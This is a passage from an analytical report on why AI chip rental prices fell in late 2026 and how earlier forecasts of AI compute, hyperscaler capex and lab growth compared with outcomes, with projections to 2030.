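| Replacement of older chips | No clear difference | Older chips fall, newest hold steady | Little change |
| US rule on remote access | Both fall outside China | Advanced chips fall most | Rise |
| End of the scarcity premium | Small clusters fall to the price of large ones | No clear difference | Little change |
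| What was reported | Small ones fell, and some large ones rose according to Musk | B300 fell most, B200 least | H100 rents rose between June and November |

### Weaker demand

Paid token use rose 79% from October to November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose only 8%, after a 40% rise in October, because average token prices fell. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in demand, although tokens from small models need far fewer chips than tokens from large ones.

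Demand may have weakened among startups. If they have ordered more servers than they need, they will try to rent out the excess and stop renting extra chips, which would lower prices most for small clusters. Weaker demand from startups would also fit the tighter financing for new labs that FutureSearch described in November.

But reletting doesn't prove that demand is weak. In the spring, when chips were almost impossible to find, SemiAnalysis reported that companies were subletting parts of their clusters. High rents had made subletting profitable. The time it takes to find a tenant would be a better measure of demand than the number of servers on offer, but nobody publishes it.

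### New chips and old ones

JPMorgan estimated in June that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, compared with 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Many of the 2027 chips will also be more powerful. This expected supply can lower rents now, because an owner whose leases end soon has good reason to cut its price and sign customers before the new chips arrive. SemiAnalysis thinks this is why SpaceX moved early, as most of its leases are short and it will install many new chips in 2027.

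SpaceX's H200 offer is the best evidence for this explanation. The $5 rate for early 2027 was 23% below the $6.53 customers were paying in late November, which suggests SpaceX expected rents to fall. But a single offer from an owner with 50,000 chips to rent out may not be representative.

The B300's rental price fell most, from at least 44% above the B200's in mid-October to only 14% above it by 28 November. This may be because of chips that had already arrived. Cloud companies were installing large clusters of the closely related GB300 throughout 2026, and these compete most directly with the B300. Expected supply doesn't explain the pattern, since a new generation should lower the prices of the oldest chips first.

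The B300's fall also counts against the idea that customers were mainly replacing old chips with new ones. If they had been, rents for the newest chip should have held up best, and rents for the H100 and H200 shouldn't have risen in late November. Anthropic may well be replacing its old H200s, but other customers still want them at some price. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September paper from Ornn, argues that freely downloadable models keep older chips useful. It estimates that a company can run such models on rented chips for 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens if it keeps the chips fully busy. Ornn earns money from people who trade and finance chips, so it benefits if they believe old chips remain valuable.

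Servers may also go unsold because of a shortage of data-centre buildings or electricity, even while customers are waiting for chips. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, estimates that the world will need more than 60 GW of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the AI servers it expects manufacturers to ship. Such a shortage would by itself keep rents high, so it can't explain why they fell, but it means that unsold servers aren't necessarily a sign of weak demand.

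### The rule on remote access

US export rules had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia. A new US Commerce Department rule blocks these rentals. The Information, quoted by Parekh, reports that SemiAnalysis expects the rule to increase the supply of chips in the United States as companies redirect them there from Asia.

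The rule should lower rents outside China, where data centres lose some customers, and raise them inside China, where those customers have to look instead. In the region around Beijing and Tianjin, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). With eight chips per server, that is an increase from about $1.67 to $2.46 per chip-hour.

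However, the rule was still new in late November, so it can't have caused most of that 48% increase. It probably didn't start the fall elsewhere either, because B300 rents had been dropping since mid-October. It could have added to both changes, and the December and January figures will be a better test of its effect. The Chinese data also need caution, because the article covers one region and one type of server and draws on research from financial firms that presents companies renting out chips as good investments.

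Even after rising by about half in five months, Chinese rents were about 10% below the $2.74 in October's index of deals. China may therefore just have been catching up with a shortage that had already raised rents elsewhere, but the rise is useful evidence against a worldwide drop in demand.

### The scarcity premium

When chips were hard to find, small customers paid more per hour than large ones. SpaceX charged them $15 or more, while Google's contract works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour. Cutting the price for small customers to between $10 and $12 removed the difference. This explanation fits the evidence on small clusters better than the other explanations, but it describes how prices changed more than why. A scarcity premium can disappear because supply has grown, demand has slowed, or buyers have stopped reserving chips they might not need.

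Musk's figures support this. He said on 28 November that prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). If he is right, the companies that train large models are still short of suitable clusters, and the surplus consists mostly of small groups of chips that they can't easily use.

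He also said that SpaceX's average rent was rising. This could be true even if market prices had not gone up, because adding a large customer at a higher rate raises the average. Anthropic's original contract, which included many older chips, came to about $5.20 per chip-hour, and Google began paying more than twice that in October. No published index tracks rents for large linked clusters separately, so outsiders can't check his claim about them.

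The evidence fits a rise in supply and an end to panic buying better than it fits a fall in total demand. Token use was still growing, rental prices in China had risen, and Anthropic was taking on more capacity than it gave back. But some startups appear to have ordered too much, and a mild slowdown in demand growth would have had much the same effect on prices.

### How far rents could fall

Owners can still make good money at the lower rents. At $10.87 an hour, a B300 that is always rented brings in about $95,000 a year. At FutureSearch's estimate of $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, with 480,000 GB300 chips to the gigawatt, each chip and its share of the building cost $104,000 to $125,000. The rent would repay that in 13 to 16 months, before electricity and staff costs. At half the rent, it would take about 26 to 32 months, so owners would still have reason to order chips if they could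 keep them rented.

Few owners earn the hourly price on all their chips, though. Those with five-year contracts will receive the agreed rent as long as their tenants can pay, so a fall in the index barely affects them at first. It affects owners with short leases sooner, because they have to find new tenants at the current market price. These owners gained most from the shortage, and SemiAnalysis named them among the shortage's clearest winners in the spring.

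## Forecasts of compute demand and their record

Chip rental prices reflect the current market, but a company planning a data centre has to guess what customers will want two or three years later. Forecasters extrapolate from past growth, count the chips and buildings companies plan to make, or estimate how much revenue AI could bring in.

### Extending a trend

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projected the capital expenditure (capex) of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Each company defines capex differently, so the analysis used one measure for all five, cash spending plus new finance leases, taken from their financial filings. Combined spending had grown about 70% a year, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. At that rate it would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

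Extrapolating past growth requires no theory of why spending grows, so it gives no warning when the cause disappears. The chip sales listed in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100 chips for 2023, when quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year. Extending that rate would have predicted sales of 47 million H100 equivalents in 2025. Actual sales were about 13 million because growth had slowed to about 2.5 times a year, according to You's analysis.

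### Counting chips and buildings

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems far surpass human researchers by the end of 2027. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to it, started from the chip factories and looked for the step that would limit production. AI chips had used at most 3% of the relevant silicon output of TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, so silicon wasn't the limit. The limits were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but newer chips are harder to make, so he divided by 1.2 and got growth of about 1.65 times. He also expected each unit of chip area to become 1.35 times as fast each year:

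*1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2 times as much computing power a year*

A production forecast can be too low if buyers pay manufacturers to expand faster. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were more powerful. A production forecast can also be too high, because it estimates how much factories could make without accounting for demand.

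Counting data centres has other problems. The explorer described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026. These held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a forecaster has to guess the rest. Announced projects can also run late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

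Adding up companies' contracts can count the same chips twice. Anthropic's commitments include payments to Google for cloud services, and Google's parent, Alphabet, has $924 billion of purchase commitments. Both totals probably include spending on some of the same machines.

### Estimating what AI could earn

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its spending, while it earned roughly $50 to $100 billion, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*. A simple version of such a calculation is

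*yearly revenue needed = amount spent ÷ years the equipment lasts ÷ share of revenue left to pay for it*

Suppose hyperscalers spend $740 billion in a year, three-quarters of it on AI, and half of AI revenue is left after other costs. If the equipment lasts six years, Alphabet's usual figure for its servers, covering the cost of that year's AI purchases takes $185 billion of revenue in each of the six years. If it lasts four years, as Dean assumed for chips, the figure rises to $278 billion a year. The next year's purchases would require additional revenue.

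Forecasts of this kind have mostly erred by underestimating revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had $105 billion of annualised revenue by August 2026, more than the top of Cahn's range for the whole industry. For *AI 2027*, FutureSearch studied the companies that had grown fastest from $1 billion to $100 billion of revenue, and projected that the leading AI company would reach $100 billion in mid-2027. Anthropic was at $81 billion in October 2026. If it kept growing as it did from July to October, it would pass $100 billion around January 2027.

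The method can also leave out demand that doesn't depend on current sales. Investors may fund years of research before a lab earns enough to cover it, and Meta can buy chips to choose which advertisements to show.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasters expected growth to slow sharply. At the start of 2025, analysts' average forecast for hyperscaler capex in 2026 was about $314 billion, a figure calculated from the revisions in Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*. Hyperscalers had spent $241 billion in 2024, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, so analysts expected growth of only about 14% a year from 2024 to 2026. Late in 2025, CreditSights forecast in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* that spending would rise by 36% in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported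 the same figures that December.

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 were betting on something closer to a slump.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: world stock, end of 2025 | April 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| *AI 2027*: leading lab's share, around the end of 2025 | April 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold, 11% of those running |
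| *AI 2027*: leading lab's compute used to serve customers, 2025 | April 2025 | 30% | About half at OpenAI |
| Epoch AI: capex of five companies, first quarter of 2026 | February 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |
| Epoch AI: the same, all of 2026 | February 2026 | $770 billion | $720–740 billion planned by four of the five |
| CreditSights: capex of five companies, 2026 | Late 2025 | $602 billion | As above |
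| Analysts' average: hyperscaler capex, 2026 | Early 2025 | About $314 billion | As above |
| Investors after DeepSeek's release | January 2025 | Far fewer chips needed | Nvidia's data-centre revenue up 44% in three quarters |

Dean's estimate of the world stock was close, but he made it less than nine months ahead, when companies had already ordered many of the chips. His forecast of 100 million H100e for the end of 2027 is a harder test. For the stock to reach that level from 20 million at the end of 2025, additions would have to double each year, from about 13 million in 2025 to 27 million in 2026 and 53 million in 2027, which is slower than they have been growing.

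Dean was less accurate about how the leading lab would use its chips. He expected the share that served customers to fall from 33% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and to 13% by late 2027, as the lab kept more compute for automated research. At OpenAI, the share rose to about half. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, which Epoch AI thinks may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Counting a full quarter would raise the share to about 60%. At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell from about 40% in 2025 to 27% in the first half of 2026, close to the 28% that Dean forecast for the leading lab in 2026.

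Dean also assigned 40% of the leading lab's compute to training runs in 2024 and 4% to experiments, but final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Dean would count a large run that never led to a product as training, while Epoch AI would count it as an experiment.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that compute had grown mostly on pace and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. They put overall AI progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. Their best guess was that no lab had carried out a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If so, the labs got roughly the chips that Dean expected but did not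 carry out the giant training runs that were supposed to use many of them.

Epoch AI's capex trend has held up well so far, and its first-quarter forecast was within 1% of actual spending. The total for the year now depends mainly on Oracle, which isn't among the four companies Fitzgerald tracks. The cash squeeze Epoch AI projected has also begun. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The four companies' twelve-month free cash flow (the cash left after capex) had fallen 70% in a year to $62 billion.

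The forecasts of slower growth did much worse. The average forecast in early 2025 was less than half of what four companies now plan to spend. CreditSights was closer, but those four companies alone plan to spend about a fifth more than it forecast for five. One cause of such errors is that forecasters rely on companies' cautious guidance. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast for the rest of the decade by 25%, partly because the earlier forecast had used suppliers' guidance and the suppliers kept beating it.

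Forecasts of what AI can do were also mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts and found that almost no one except the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

This record is weaker evidence for optimism than the number of forecasts suggests. The forecasts all cover the same boom, and most of their errors have the same cause: unexpectedly strong demand for AI. Anyone who simply predicted more growth would have done well. No forecasting method has yet been tested in a downturn in AI spending, and forecasts that extend past trends would be the last to predict one.

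### The ceiling on the largest labs' growth

The largest labs have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and a share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic. If they hold 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples, their share rises by a third each year. The time to reach any given share is

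*years = ln(target share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(labs' growth ÷ world growth)*

Their share would double to 40% in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five years. The other rows in the table use the 2025 estimates given earlier, or slower growth in the world total.

| Labs | Starting share | Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI's example | 20% | 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
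| The same, with slower world growth | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 |
| The same, at their 2025 growth | 18% | 4.9× | 3× | 3.0 |
| The five largest labs, at their 2025 growth | 38% | 4.2× | 3× | 2.2 |

In practice, the labs' share would become harder to increase before it reached 80%, because Google won't readily give up the chips that run its search engine, and Chinese companies will keep theirs. Dean expected the five labs to reach about 65% by the end of 2027, including 12% for xAI, which has since rented out much of its computing power to Anthropic and others.

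Once the labs can no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry. If each dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the usual gain, spending would have to grow about 3.1 times a year (4 ÷ 1.3) to sustain fourfold growth. In 2025, new installed compute grew 2.7 times while hyperscaler capex grew 70%, which suggests a gain of about 60% per dollar, although some of that gain may reflect AI taking a larger share of the budget. Even at 60%, spending would have to grow 2.5 times a year.

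AI capex was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.5 to $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $6 to $9.5 trillion in 2029. One trillion dollars is almost 1% of current world output, so the 2029 figure would be between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the ceiling applies to compute measured in H100e, and Li found that the capacity to run agents has been growing faster than that. Reaching the ceiling also wouldn't mean that demand had fallen, since a lab might want four times as many chips but be able to get only twice as many.

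### Three meanings of a slowdown

People who predict a "slowdown" may mean a lower growth rate, a flat level of spending, or a fall in use.

A lower growth rate is the mildest kind of slowdown. The four companies that Fitzgerald tracks spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If their spending rose by only 40% in 2027, they would still spend more than $1 trillion.

If companies spend the same amount on chips every year, chip makers' sales stop growing, but the installed stock keeps growing because each year's purchases add to it. The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. It assumes that companies add 33 million more in 2026, 2.5 times as many as they added in 2025, and that annual spending stays flat after that.

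| End of year | Stock if chips improve 30% a year | Growth | Stock if chips don't improve | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | – | 53 million | – |
| 2027 | 96 million | 81% | 86 million | 62% |
| 2028 | 152 million | 58% | 119 million | 38% |
| 2029 | 224 million | 48% | 152 million | 28% |
| 2030 | 318 million | 42% | 185 million | 22% |

The table ignores old chips that owners switch off. If chips last six years, only about 7 million H100e would be gone by the end of 2030, but if they last four, all 53 million bought by 2026 would be gone. In the four-year case, the stock would stop growing at 132 million if chips didn't improve, but would still reach 265 million, five times as much as in 2026, if they did. Flat spending could therefore badly hurt Nvidia's shareholders while the labs' compute kept growing quickly.

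A fall in use means that people and labs run less computation than before, so chips sit idle even if the number installed is still growing.

Total capex can also understate growth in AI compute. By Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers' spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, yet additions of AI compute grew fastest that year because companies spent less on other things. A flat total in some future year could also hide a shift in spending toward AI or away from it.

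### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

If OpenAI's plan for 2027 means 12 GW, as Epoch AI assumes, and the new chips match the performance per watt of Nvidia's GB200, the company would have about 14 million H100e, or more if the chips are more efficient. Dean forecast that each of the two or three largest labs would have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, with the leading lab using about 10 GW. The plan fits his forecast fairly well, although he made the forecast when OpenAI had less than a tenth of that power.

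The consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030. The figure appears in a sponsored article in The Information, which puts the investment at close to $7 trillion and quotes executives of three companies that rent out AI chips.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Low double-digit GW in 2027 | Raises money on the promise of growth |
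| Amazon, Alphabet and other hyperscalers | Significantly more capex in 2027 than in 2026 | Sell cloud services and want investors to accept the cost |
| Fitzgerald | About $1 trillion of capex by four companies in 2027 | Consultant and technology investor |
| Epoch AI | More than $1 trillion by five companies in 2027 | Research group, also sells custom research |
| Dean | 100 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2027 | Wrote it to support a scenario of very fast AI progress |
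| Analysts' average, published by Vanguard | $1.1 trillion in 2027, then $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030 | Vanguard sells investment funds |
| S&P Global | $1.2 trillion of AI infrastructure revenue in 2030 | Sells market research |
| McKinsey | 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030 | Advises companies on such investments |

On average, the analysts forecast flat spending from 2027 onwards. If chips improve by 30% a year and the same share of the money goes to AI, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow from 53 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to about 450 million at the end of 2030. In early 2025, analysts also expected spending to level off and were badly wrong. They may be right this time, because the companies have much less spare cash than they had then.

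S&P Global expects revenue to grow from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, or 28% a year, based on interviews with 163 suppliers and its own modelling. If chips improve by 30% a year, purchases of compute would grow by about two-thirds annually, which is far below the recent rate of 2.5 times a year but still substantial. S&P Global also expects revenue from inference to overtake revenue from training in 2027 and reach $532 billion by 2030, compared with $336 billion for training and fine-tuning.

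McKinsey's figure of 156 GW implies slow growth by the labs' standards, although the sponsored article uses it to show how much money the industry needs. The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 would have drawn about 17 GW if they were as efficient as OpenAI's mix of chips. Even if all 156 GW were for AI, power use would have to grow by only about 55% a year to reach that level, while OpenAI's tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

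The forecasts for 2027 are the most reliable because companies have already planned that spending and partly committed to it. Meta, for example, has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029, and Alphabet has $924 billion of commitments spread over several years. Companies haven't yet ordered most of the chips they would install in 2029 and 2030, so they can still cut those plans cheaply.
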